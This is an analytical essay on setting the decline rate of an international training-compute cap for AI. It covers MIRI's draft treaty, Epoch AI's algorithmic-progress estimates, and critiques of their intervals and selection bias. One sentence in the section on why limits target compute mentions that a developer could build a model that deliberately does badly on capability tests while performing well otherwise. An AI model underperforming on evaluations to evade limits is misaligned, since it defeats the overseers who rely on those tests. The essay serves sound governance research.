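# Choosing how fast a training-compute cap should fall when the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain

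## Why a cap on training compute has to fall over time

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. A compute cap is a legal limit on that number for any one model. Some researchers who want governments to slow or halt the development of the most powerful AI systems favour such a cap, mainly because developers can calculate a model's training compute before training starts. But AI researchers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from fewer operations, so a fixed cap allows stronger models every year. Whoever sets the cap therefore has to lower it over time to keep its effect, and has to decide how fast.

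Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made an early public call for a falling cap on training compute. In a 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, he asked governments to set a worldwide ceiling on the computing power anyone may use in training, and to "move it downward over the coming years" as training algorithms become more efficient. He gave neither a starting figure nor a rate of decline. In 2025, MIRI's technical governance team proposed a starting figure but no rate.

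### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Performing 10^24 FLOP in a week would take about 5,300 of these chips at full rated speed (own calculation), and more in practice, because chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data.

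A developer can also estimate the total from the design of the model. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard approximation that training compute is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the model) multiplied by the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). A model with 100 billion parameters and 1.7 trillion training tokens needs about 10^24 FLOP (own calculation). Developers fix both quantities before training begins, and they have a strong reason to estimate accurately because a large run costs millions of dollars.

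### Why the limit is on compute

A government worried about dangerous models would rather limit what the models can do than the compute used to train them. But developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, and by then it may be impossible to contain, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* points out. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why it is harder to intervene after training. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, which is a large enough operation to find and stop, but a few chips are enough to run the model afterwards. Anyone holding the finished model can also copy it like any other file, and no state could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy.

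Outsiders can also check compute, because the companies that rent out computing power can see how much a customer uses without looking at the customer's code or data. Testing a model's abilities requires much closer access, and a developer can stay under a limit on test scores by building a model that does badly on the tests and well at everything else.

One objection is that compute is a poor proxy for danger. Heim and Koessler argue that more compute tends to lower a model's loss (its error in predicting text), lower loss tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk, but that each link is imperfect. They conclude that a compute threshold should serve as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and should not by itself determine what developers must do. European law mostly follows this approach. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators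 presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer may still build it, but must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

A compute threshold has to be far more accurate when it is used as a cap than when it is used as a filter. If a filter catches a harmless model, someone does unnecessary paperwork, whereas a cap forbids the model outright. A cap that is too loose also lets a dangerous model through with no second check behind it. Using a cap anyway is reasonable because nothing better is available before training, but any drift in the relation between compute and capability matters more for a cap than for a filter.

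Some developers have recently looked for a measure that drifts less than compute. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Such a limit would need no schedule to keep up with better pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training), because the improvement would show up in the measurement. However, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss, from which perplexity derives, does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills like solving science problems and writing code. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that companies split text into tokens differently, so their per-token figures are not comparable. Perplexity also can't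 be measured until a model has been trained, only forecast, whereas the number of operations can be calculated from the training plan.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The calculations from here on use one example, a cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP. The figure comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which includes a full treaty text for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty is meant to prevent anyone from building AI far beyond human ability until people know how to do so safely.

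The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP (the Strict Threshold). Runs between 10^22 FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) and 10^24 FLOP need advance approval, and inspectors may monitor them and order a pause. Anyone may train below 10^22 FLOP without approval. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement, many of which are already publicly available. The draft counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so developers gain nothing by switching to lower-precision arithmetic.

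These numbers are low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for its R1 model, which was near the frontier in 2025. MIRI chose a figure below that as a precaution against what nobody can yet predict.

A technical body proposes changes to the thresholds, overseen by an Executive Council whose only members at first are the United States and China. If delay would pose a security risk, the body's director may change a threshold immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, and each member has a veto. The draft therefore allows the cap to be lowered but sets no timetable for doing so, and if the two governments disagree, the old cap stands. Heim and Koessler distinguish a fixed value that officials revise, as in this draft, from a value that changes by a rule written in advance. Under a rule that lowers the cap over time, the cap would keep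 falling even if the governments disagreed.

### How a fixed cap loosens

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability, whether from better algorithms or better data. Its usual measure is the halving time, the number of months that requirement takes to halve. The best-known estimate, by Ho and colleagues, is about eight months.

If that estimate is right and the cap stays at 10^24 FLOP, then after eight months a developer who uses the full allowance can legally train a model that would have needed 2 × 10^24 FLOP on the first day. After sixteen months the equivalent is 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the amount used to train DeepSeek-R1, and after four years it is 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP (own calculations).

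Effective compute is actual training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date. If the reference date is the day the cap begins, the two are equal at first, and effective compute then exceeds actual compute as algorithms become more efficient. Capability depends on effective compute, but the cap directly limits only actual compute.

Critics of thresholds already in law usually make a different complaint. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) criticizes the European threshold for staying fixed while the compute used to train frontier models doubles about every six months. That growth matters a great deal for a reporting rule, since more and more models exceed the threshold. Under a cap, training compute can't grow past the limit, so better algorithms and data become the main way for newly trained models to improve.

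MIRI's draft would also restrict research into more efficient training, and inspectors would approve a monitored run only if it used methods from an agreed list. If these restrictions worked perfectly, the compute requirement would stop falling and a fixed cap would be enough. Scher and colleagues do not count on this, since one of their reasons for monitoring mid-sized runs is to keep the technical body informed of any progress that happens despite the ban. The restrictions may slow algorithmic progress, but how much depends on how well states enforce them, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain as well as the historical rate of progress.

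### The schedule

Because progress of this kind multiplies, it is convenient to measure it in orders of magnitude (OOM), where one OOM is a factor of ten. Let C₀ be the cap on its first day, t the time in years, and d the decline rate, meaning how many OOM the cap falls each year. The schedule is

C(t) = C₀ × 10^(−dt)

Let g be the true rate of algorithmic progress, also in OOM per year. Efficiency has then grown by a factor of 10^(gt) since the first day, and the largest effective compute that the law allows is

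E(t) = C₀ × 10^(−dt) × 10^(gt) = C₀ × 10^((g − d)t)

The allowed effective compute stays constant only if d, the rate at which the cap falls, equals g, the rate of algorithmic progress. If d is smaller, the allowed effective compute still grows without limit, but more slowly than under a fixed cap. If d is larger, it shrinks, and the law eventually forbids models that it allowed on the first day.

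Some published estimates are halving times and others are yearly factors. A halving time of H months means a yearly factor of 2^(12/H), or about 3.61/H OOM per year. The last column of the table applies each rate to the running example (own calculations).

| Halving time | Yearly fall in compute needed | OOM per year | Where a cap of 10^24 FLOP must stand after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 0.26 | 5.5 × 10^23 |
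| 8 months | 2.8 times | 0.45 | 3.5 × 10^23 |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 0.72 | 1.9 × 10^23 |
| 2 months | 64 times | 1.81 | 1.6 × 10^22 |

Halving times are easy to misread when they are short. Cutting the halving time from eight months to two quadruples the rate of progress in OOM per year, so one year at the faster rate brings as much progress as four years at the slower rate.

Setting d equal to g holds capability constant, though that aim is open to dispute. Heim and Koessler treat the pace of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast a threshold should fall. They argue that society may learn to cope with models of a given ability, and that AI may help defenders more than attackers, in which case the threshold could fall more slowly, stay put or even rise. They also worry that cheaper training brings small companies and university groups under rules meant for large companies.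 Their argument about coping and defence is sound as far as it goes, but "upper limit" seems too strong because, as they acknowledge, malicious actors may also become more numerous. A model of fixed ability would then grow more dangerous, and the threshold would have to fall faster than g. Constant capability is a sensible baseline from which to argue for a faster or slower fall.

A falling cap limits effective compute by using a forecast of efficiency gains instead of a measurement. A law could state the limit in effective compute directly, as "no more than 10^24 FLOP at first-day efficiency", and nobody would need to pick d for a schedule. But to apply that rule to a proposed run, an official would have to know how much efficiency had improved since the first day. There is no agreed way to measure that, or even agreement on which test of performance to use.

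The cap also cannot keep falling forever. MIRI would let anyone train without monitoring below 10^22 FLOP. The cap in the running example reaches that level after about four years and five months with an eight-month halving time, and after thirteen months with a two-month halving time (own calculations). Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest cluster that the draft allows outside monitored facilities, can do 10^22 FLOP in around a week. Enforcing a lower cap means finding ever smaller groups of chips, and Barnett expects the approach to become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card is ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. The schedule therefore gains years, or perhaps only months, and how long also depends on g.

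Whoever writes the schedule has to choose d before knowing g. Barnett cites estimates of algorithmic progress from 3 to 60 times a year. To hold effective compute constant for one year, the cap would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP under the low estimate and 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP under the high one (own calculation). The power to revise the cap later helps, but the cap in force at any moment still depends on a guess about progress that hasn't been fully measured. A cap that falls too fast is easier to correct than one that falls too slowly. If it falls too fast, people lose the use of models that would have been safe, but only until the cap is raised again. If it falls too slowly, a developer may lawfully train an unsafe model, and lowering the cap later would not recall it.

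## The eight-month halving time and what its interval leaves out

Anyone looking for a single figure for g will soon find the eight-month halving time. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists it first among three estimates but leaves out the interval. Ho and colleagues published an interval and later widened it considerably. But even the wider interval describes average progress between 2012 and 2023, and setting a cap requires a rate for future years.

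### From test scores to a halving time

Ho and colleagues estimated algorithmic progress mostly from scores that other researchers had already reported. Training models with old and new methods and comparing how much compute each needs would be the most direct way to measure it. They gathered more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and from 25 tests of their own. For 231 of these they knew the publication date, parameter count, training set size and a score on one of three standard texts: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which come from Wikipedia, and Penn Treebank, an older collection. In the main fit they kept at most three models per paper, so that one team's many variants would not count as many separate pieces of evidence.

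The score is perplexity. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions of the next token are, on average, as uncertain as a random pick among 20 equally likely tokens. The equations use the loss, L, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity.

Language models improved over these years partly because developers made them bigger and partly because methods got better. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues started from a scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

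L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the size of the training set. E is a floor on the loss, and A and B are constants. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the loss falls as N or D grows.

They then assumed that a year of better methods has the same effect as multiplying N and D by fixed factors. With Y for the publication date and Y₀ for a reference year, the equation becomes

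L = (A/N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

The new coefficients a and b measure how much the two terms shrink each year with N and D held fixed. The floor E has gone because the data were too noisy to locate it. From the fitted values one can work out how long better methods take to be worth a doubling of the parameters (T_N) or of the training data (T_D):

T_N = (α/a) × ln 2  and  T_D = (β/b) × ln 2

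Training compute is about 6ND, so the growth rates of the two efficiencies add. Since a doubling time is inversely proportional to a growth rate, the halving time for compute is

T_C = 1/(1/T_N + 1/T_D)

The fit gave α = 0.068, a = 0.004, β = 0.040 and b = 0.036. These values make T_N nearly 12 years and T_D about 9.2 months, which combine to give a T_C of about 8.7 months (calculated here from the rounded coefficients). The published T_C is 8.4 months, the median of many refits.

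On these numbers, nearly all the progress came from using data better and almost none from using parameters better, but that breakdown is unreliable. Neither a nor b is statistically significantly different from zero, and when one is higher in a refit, the other tends to be lower. Their combined effect is much steadier. The method also doesn't separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better training data, though this doesn't matter for a cap.

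The test scores also depend on how testers prepare the text. A change in preparation can shift perplexity by about 10%, which is also the estimated reduction from a year of algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues reply that testing habits are unlikely to have improved by that much every year, which seems right. The small size of the models is harder to dismiss. About 80% of those with known training compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, while the cap in the running example starts at 10^24, a hundred times the top of that range. If the gain from a new method depends on how much compute goes into training, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds for some of the largest gains, the rate measured among small models may not hold near the cap.

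### Why choosing one equation narrows the interval

Ho and colleagues calculated their interval by bootstrapping. They drew a new set of models at random from the original set, allowing repeats, refitted the equation, and recorded the halving time. After a hundred rounds, the median was 8.4 months and the 95% interval ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The compute requirement therefore falls by a factor of 2.7 per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3 (own calculations). In later calculations, "the narrow distribution" means this estimate.

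Bootstrapping measures how much the estimated halving time would change if researchers had published a somewhat different set of models, assuming the equation is correct. With only a hundred refits, each end of a 95% interval also depends on two or three of them. The end with shorter halving times matters most to someone trying not to set a cap too high.

The equation was one of about 90 versions the team tried, combining 15 forms of the equation with six strengths of a penalty that keeps coefficients small. Some forms let the rate of progress differ between test texts, and others let the exponents change over time or differ between transformers (the design behind nearly all current language models) and older designs. The team scored each version by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the rest.

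The preferred equation had an average squared error of 0.0486, slightly higher than the best equation's 0.0485. Ho and colleagues chose it because it has fewer coefficients and gives a single rate of progress for all three texts. Those are good reasons for choosing an equation to present, but a gap of 0.0001 is no reason to believe that the other equations are wrong. Reporting the interval from the preferred equation alone ignores the possibility that one of the others is right.

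When the team pooled the ten best-scoring versions, the median barely changed, at 7.8 months, but the 95% interval widened to between 1.5 and 17.6 months. In terms of yearly factors, nearly all of the widening is at the fast end. A halving time of 17.6 months means a yearly factor of 1.6, close to the old 1.8, whereas 1.5 months means a factor of 256.

Even the pooled interval was too narrow, because several of the ten fits used the same equation with a different penalty. Based on the published error scores, the ten appear to include only five or six distinct equations (own count). For the NeurIPS conference version later in 2024, Ho and colleagues corrected errors in the data and pooled one fit from each of 13 equations, to better show how much the results vary between equations. The table compares the two versions and adds yearly factors (own calculations).

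| Version and method | Median halving time | 95% interval | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, preferred equation | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 months | 2.7 times (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Preprint, ten best fits | 7.8 months | 1.5 to 17.6 months | 2.9 times (1.6 to 256) |
| Conference version, preferred equation | 6.1 months | 2.4 to 14.8 months | 3.9 times (1.8 to 32) |
| Conference version, 13 equations | 7.5 months | 0.9 to 24.6 months | 3.0 times (1.4 to about 10,000) |

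The abstract of the Ho and colleagues conference paper still reports halving "approximately every 8 months", with a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months, although the preferred equation now gives about six months. Anson Ho gives roughly the same range in a 2026 review for Epoch AI, the research group behind the study. He lists the result as a factor of 3 a year, with an interval of 1.5 to 64, which corresponds to halving times of about 20 months down to 2 months. The review calls this a 95% interval, but its ends match the 90% interval in the conference paper, so the actual 95% range is wider.

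Nobody thinks the compute needed for a given loss has been falling ten-thousandfold a year, and Ho and colleagues say they are sceptical of the fastest figures. Some of that tail comes from how the rate is calculated. The yearly rate is the sum of two fractions, a/α and b/β, whose denominators are small, poorly measured exponents. In the preprint, the interval for β runs from 0.023 to 0.062. When a refit puts an exponent near the bottom of its range, the rate rises sharply, even though nothing in the data points to a burst of progress. The tail is therefore weak evidence that progress was ever that fast, but it does show that this dataset can't rule out rates well above six times a year, which are very unlikely under the narrow distribution.

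The estimate also depends on how training data is counted. The main fit counts the tokens in the training set once, however many times the developer passed them through the model. When Ho and colleagues counted every pass and dropped models with an unknown number of passes, the preprint's median halving time fell from 8.4 months to 3.5. It was 5.7 months when they gave less weight to repeated passes, which is arguably the most realistic choice. When they instead assumed a single pass for models with an unknown number, both medians rose to about nine months. With the corrected data, one of these variants no longer showed statistically significant progress.

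### Whitfill's selection-bias argument

None of these equations has a term for the quality of a particular lab's methods, which amounts to assuming that everyone uses data and parameters about equally well at any given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this is implausible because it would mean no leading company could have better algorithms than another, or than a university group, in the same year. The omission matters because the quality of a lab's algorithms can influence the size of its training runs. Labs test their methods in small experiments before deciding how much compute to use, so they already know how good their algorithms are when they decide.

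Suppose two labs publish models in the same year, and the one with the better methods also uses ten times as much data. Its loss is lower for both reasons. The analyst can see how much data each lab used but not how good its methods were, so the fit attributes the effect of the better methods to the data as well. This makes the estimate of the exponent β too high, so the estimated rate of progress, b/β, is too low.

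Whitfill works this through in a simplified case with no floor and a model so large that only data limit it. Taking logarithms gives

ln L = ln B − β ln D − b(Y − Y₀) − βε

where ε is a lab's advantage over the average for its year. The fit leaves out the last term. He proves that the error in b/β then has the opposite sign to the covariance between ln D and ε. If labs with better methods use more data, estimated progress is too slow, and if they use less, it is too fast. The proof needs datasets to have grown over time, more data to help, and methods to have improved, all of which are safe assumptions. It also needs the covariance not to be too strongly negative.

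In theory, the covariance could be positive or negative. Companies with the largest datasets also tend to have strong engineering teams, which would make it positive. But a company that can already release the leading model with a modest dataset has little reason to pay for a massive one, which would make it negative. A related error of the first kind appears in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a later study led by Ho. When the study pooled all models instead of comparing models within one family, it attributed some of the gains from better algorithms to compute, which lowered its estimate of algorithmic progress.

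Whitfill estimates the size of the error by comparing exponents. β is about 0.37 in experiments that vary the amount of data and keep the algorithms fixed, so that selection can't affect the result, but about 0.04 in the preprint's fit. Since the rate of progress is b/β, using the experimental exponent makes estimated progress about nine times slower. An 8.4-month halving time would become more than six years, and a cap of 10^24 FLOP would need to fall only to about 9 × 10^23 in the first year (own calculations). If that were right, a cap on the eight-month schedule would fall far too fast.

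There are good reasons to doubt that selection explains the whole gap. Ho and colleagues attributed the low exponent to the size of their models, most of which fall in a range where scaling laws with quite different exponents predict similar losses. The missing floor could also contribute. The experimental exponent describes how fast loss approaches a floor above zero, and a fit without a floor needs a smaller exponent to describe the same curve. Ho and colleagues dismissed this explanation because adding a floor to the equation hardly changed the exponents. But the fit put that floor at almost exactly zero for the main test text, so it barely tested the explanation. A missing floor would also shrink b and β by about the same proportion, leaving the rate b/β roughly unchanged.

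Whitfill's equations support the same conclusion. In his simplified case, the yearly fall in the logarithm of the loss is b plus β times the growth rate of the training sets. If training sets doubled every year, the fitted coefficients imply that loss would fall by about 6% a year in total. If β were 0.37, the extra data alone would cut loss by about 23% a year, so algorithms would have to have been getting worse for the total to be only 6%. The same problem arises whenever training sets grow by more than about 12% a year (own calculations, which are rough because they borrow coefficients from the full fit). Most of the gap between 0.37 and 0.04 therefore probably has some other cause, and the factor of nine is a poor guide to the size of the bias.

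The bias can still be large without accounting for that gap. Whitfill ran simulations using the dataset sizes and dates from the original study, with invented differences in skill between labs and a true rate of 45% a year. The usual method gave a rate of 16.5% when skill and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. Converted to halving times, the true value is about 18 months and the estimates are 50 and 9 months (own calculation), the second of which is uncomfortably close to the published eight months.

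Whitfill calls the exponent comparison a first-pass argument, because the experiments and the fit could differ for many other reasons. He also warns against taking the simulated magnitudes too seriously, because they depend on how much he assumed labs differ. His forum summary, *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, describes the factor of nine as resting on "weak evidence" and puts the error in the simulations at up to four times in either direction. Ho accepts the criticism, calling it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in the Epoch AI review.

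No interval in the table allows for this problem. Resampling the same models preserves any relation between skill and compute, and collecting more models of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Whitfill suggests experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random or, failing that, looking for something that changed labs' compute without changing the quality of their algorithms.

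### Which interval a cap schedule needs

The 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months is a confidence interval for the average rate of progress from 2012 to 2023. If the preferred equation is right and the sample isn't biased, intervals calculated this way will contain that average about 95% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that future progress will stay within the same range. More data would shrink the interval, and with enough models it would be very narrow even if progress varied widely from year to year.

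The spread across reasonable methods is a different quantity, which measures how much the estimate changes when competent analysts make other defensible choices. The range of 1.5 to 64 times a year captures some of that spread, but it still describes the past and covers only the choices that someone tried. As Whitfill points out, all 13 equations could be wrong in the same direction.

A cap schedule needs a forecast interval, meaning a range for the rate of progress over the years when the cap will be in force. It has to account for uncertainty about the past average, disagreement between methods, any bias the methods share, and the possibility that the future will differ from the past. Ho and colleagues list limited insight about future progress among the weaknesses of their study. Progress could slow if researchers have already found the easy improvements, or speed up as more people and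 money go into the search. In a summary of the study, they add that future progress also depends on how far AI can take over the work of human researchers. Their data provide little evidence about whether the rate was already changing. The estimated halving time is much shorter after the start of 2017 than before it, but other dividing years show only small differences, and they warn that the test could miss a modest change.

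Suppose the future rate typically differs from the past average by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). Even if the narrow distribution is taken at face value, the 95% interval for the halving time then widens from 4.5 to 14.3 months to about 3 to 22 months (own calculation). The factor of 1.5 is only an assumption, but using the published interval as a forecast assumes a factor of exactly 1, which is harder to defend. The wider interval still doesn't account for the choice of equation or for selection bias.

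Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text after pretraining, so their eight-month figure leaves out later improvements such as better fine-tuning and prompting a model to reason step by step. A commenter under *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* notes that pretraining studies also leave out distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and so tend to understate how quickly others can match an existing model. A developer under a cap could use all of these methods, and some need very little compute. Leaving them out makes the eight-month halving time too long for setting a schedule, while selection bias could make it too long or too short.

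No formula combines all this into one range, so it takes judgement. In the Epoch AI review, Ho's best guess is that algorithmic progress across all training, including the later stages, is a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. This interval is closer to what someone setting a cap needs than the one he published in 2024, but it is a guess about the present rate, so they would still have to allow for later changes.

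## Estimates since 2024 and how far they disagree

Ho's guess of 10 times a year is about three times the yearly factor that he and his colleagues published in 2024. In the interim, several researchers made new estimates from newer models, and the central figures now range from about 2 to about 60 times a year. Much of the disagreement is noise, because few companies disclose how much compute they use and every method relies on a small number of models. But the researchers also measured different things, some of which matter more to a cap than others.

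### Catch-up and frontier progress

Catch-up progress is the rate of decline in the compute needed to match an already achieved capability. Anyone with release dates, test scores and compute figures can measure it directly. Frontier progress is the increase, due to better algorithms, in the best capability attainable with a given compute budget. It is harder to measure because it requires comparison with training runs that nobody did, such as training a giant model in 2012 with that year's methods.

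Catch-up is probably faster because, once a strong model exists, developers can distil it into a smaller one or use it to write training material, and they know the goal is achievable. An early example in Ho's Epoch AI review is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model it was distilled from, with 3% of the training compute. Researchers don't usually count the larger model's compute towards the smaller one's total, so this looks like a thirtyfold gain in efficiency. But distillation would not have helped anyone train a better model than the original with the larger budget.

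A cap should fall at the rate of catch-up progress for as long as developers have access to models stronger than the cap allows. In the running example, they have that access from the first day, because anyone can download DeepSeek-R1, which took four times as much compute to train as the cap permits. Suppose the strongest available teacher took 10^26 FLOP to train with first-day methods. If catch-up progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of 20 each year, developers under a fixed cap of 10^24 FLOP could match that teacher after about 18 months. At a factor of 3 a year, they would need more than four years (own calculations).

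After that, distillation adds little, because the cap prevents anyone from training a stronger teacher. Only frontier progress can then make a new model better than the best old one. If the cap fell at the slower frontier rate, newly trained models would therefore catch up with the best existing one and then stay roughly level with it. That is a valid argument for the slower rate if all existing models are safe, but nobody can be sure that the best one would be safe in the hands of anyone with a modest number of chips.

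Governments could bring the two rates closer together by restricting access to the strongest models, or by counting a teacher model's compute towards its student's total. Neither measure would do much about models people have already downloaded.

### Estimates from newer models

The fastest estimate comes from Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft agreement, who measured catch-up among models released from 2023 to 2025. He combined Epoch AI's compute figures with an index that averages ten benchmarks (standard tests of skills such as mathematics and coding). For each of a series of scores, he fitted a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and took the slope as the rate of progress at that score. The median rate was 16 times a year. A weighted average, with weights Scher chose by judgement, was 57 times a year, which he rounds to 60.

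Most of these lines are based on between two and eight models, and their slopes range from 2 to 30,000 times a year. The steepest is for a score of 45. xAI's Grok 3 reached that score first, using an enormous amount of compute, and about a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored similarly and had probably used far less. The slope is so steep because of when the two models were released, not because algorithms became ten times better in a week. Excluding this score lowers the weighted average from 57 to about 25 times a year (own calculation), so 16 is the safer summary.

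Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B were driving the result. Many people believe that both companies made up for inefficient training by using more compute, which makes it easy for the next developer to look efficient. Scher responded by removing the models that define each line, one at a time, and refitting the line. Most slopes stayed high, and when he dropped both models Shah had named, the average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Shah accepted that he had been wrong about this.

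His other complaint was that a method whose answers vary so widely can't be reliable, and Scher's own check partly supports this. At a score of 10, removing a single model could put the slope anywhere from 1.2 times to ten million times a year. Scher's overall judgement is 20 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The two agree that catch-up is well above 3 times a year.

Shah also gave reasons to think that benchmarks overstate progress. Developers may tune newer models to well-known tests, and test questions leak into training data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* checks the first of these by comparing models' estimated abilities on benchmarks that leading labs report with their estimated abilities on benchmarks that the labs don't report. The models did slightly better on the reported ones, a difference equivalent to roughly doubling training compute (own calculation), but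 chance could explain it.

Shah's remaining worry was that newer models score higher partly because they reason at length before answering, which shifts some of the compute from training to running the model. This is a flaw in a measure of total compute, but not in one used to set a cap on training compute, because the law counts only training. If a developer can reach a dangerous ability by using more compute when running the model, the cap does not prevent it.

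Ho's team used more of the available data than Scher did, by placing 179 models on a single scale of capability built from 38 benchmarks. They assumed that

s = k ln F + b

where s is a model's capability, F is its training compute and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. The constant k says how much capability a given proportional increase in compute adds. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

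To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, since each family shares one training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6 times a year. This estimate follows the leading models and excludes those known to be distilled, so it is closer to frontier progress than Scher's figures are. Including the distilled models lowered it only slightly, to about 5 times a year. This is some evidence against distillation explaining most of the fast estimates, but labs often don't disclose which models they distilled, so the two datasets may differ less than they appear to.

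The estimate depends almost entirely on k. Finding k from Llama 2 alone gives 4 times a year, and finding it from Llama 3.1 gives 20. Together, the model families' intervals run from 1 to 50. Using all the models to find k gave only 2.7 times a year when the fit ignored release dates, but 20 (95% interval 7 to 40) in a regression that included them. These two results differ so much because compute and methods improved together and their effects can't be separated in the data. When the team drew lines the way Scher did, they got a median of 10 and a range from 2 to 400.

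Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, replaced benchmark scores with METR's time horizon. METR is an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and its time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, 1% more training compute lengthened the horizon by about 0.45%. Horizons have grown faster over the years than extra compute can explain, and Whitfill and his co-authors attributed the rest to algorithms:

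growth of algorithms = (growth of the time horizon / 0.45) − growth of training compute

They estimated 1.265 natural-log units a year, which is a factor of about 3.5, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.9 to 37 times. The estimate includes gains from the later stages of training and measures something closer to useful work than a test score is. Its weakness is that the 0.45 comes from only two model families.

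It also averages over a long period. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, reports that METR's time horizon doubled every 196 days over 2019 to 2025 but every 131 days from 2023. If training compute grew by a factor of 4.5 a year in both periods, the equation gives algorithmic progress of about 4 times a year for the whole period and about 16 times a year since 2023 (own calculations). The 16 is rough because the 0.45 comes from models released before reasoning models became common, but it suggests that some of the gap between 3.5 and Scher's figures comes from the dates covered.

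Ho had access to most of these studies when he made his guess in February 2026. None of them fully measures the gains made after pretraining, because companies publish so little about the compute they spend there. The available evidence suggests these gains are large. For example, the first reasoning models raised scores on some mathematics and science tests about as much as ten times more training compute would have. But Ho estimates progress of only 2 to 5 times a year from comparing GPT-3 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much training compute and does far better on a broad test of knowledge. He calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and says his guess might change from day to day.

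Ho's 80% interval of 2 to 50 times a year is symmetric on a logarithmic scale, running from 0.30 to 1.70 OOM per year around a centre of 1.0. In later calculations, "the wide distribution" means a normal distribution for g with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.55 OOM per year, which reproduces this interval. It gives about a 64% chance that the true rate is above 6.3 times a year, the top of the narrow distribution's 95% interval (own calculation). It also gives about a 3% chance that algorithms get worse over time, an unwanted result of the bell shape that does no harm at the fast end, where a cap is most likely to fail.

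### Gains that depend on scale

The equations above all assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tests that assumption. The researchers trained small models with and without particular innovations and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Adding published estimates for other innovations brought the total to less than a factor of 100 for 2012 to 2023. An eight-month halving time implies a factor of about 22,000 over the same period.

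Two changes seem to account for most of the missing gain, and both have a larger effect in bigger runs. One is the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time. Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute to reach one level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. The other is Chinchilla scaling, which corrected the rule developers used to divide compute between model size and training data. Extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical size for a notable model in 2023, the reductions in compute are 352-fold from transformers, 3.7-fold from Chinchilla scaling, and 2.6-fold from everything else. The total reduction is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale.

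This matters because training compute was growing about fourfold a year while researchers collected their data. Each year's models gained more from the transformer than the previous year's, even if nobody had invented anything new. Researchers who compare models over time count that difference as algorithmic progress. Under a cap, compute stops growing and that part of the progress stops too.

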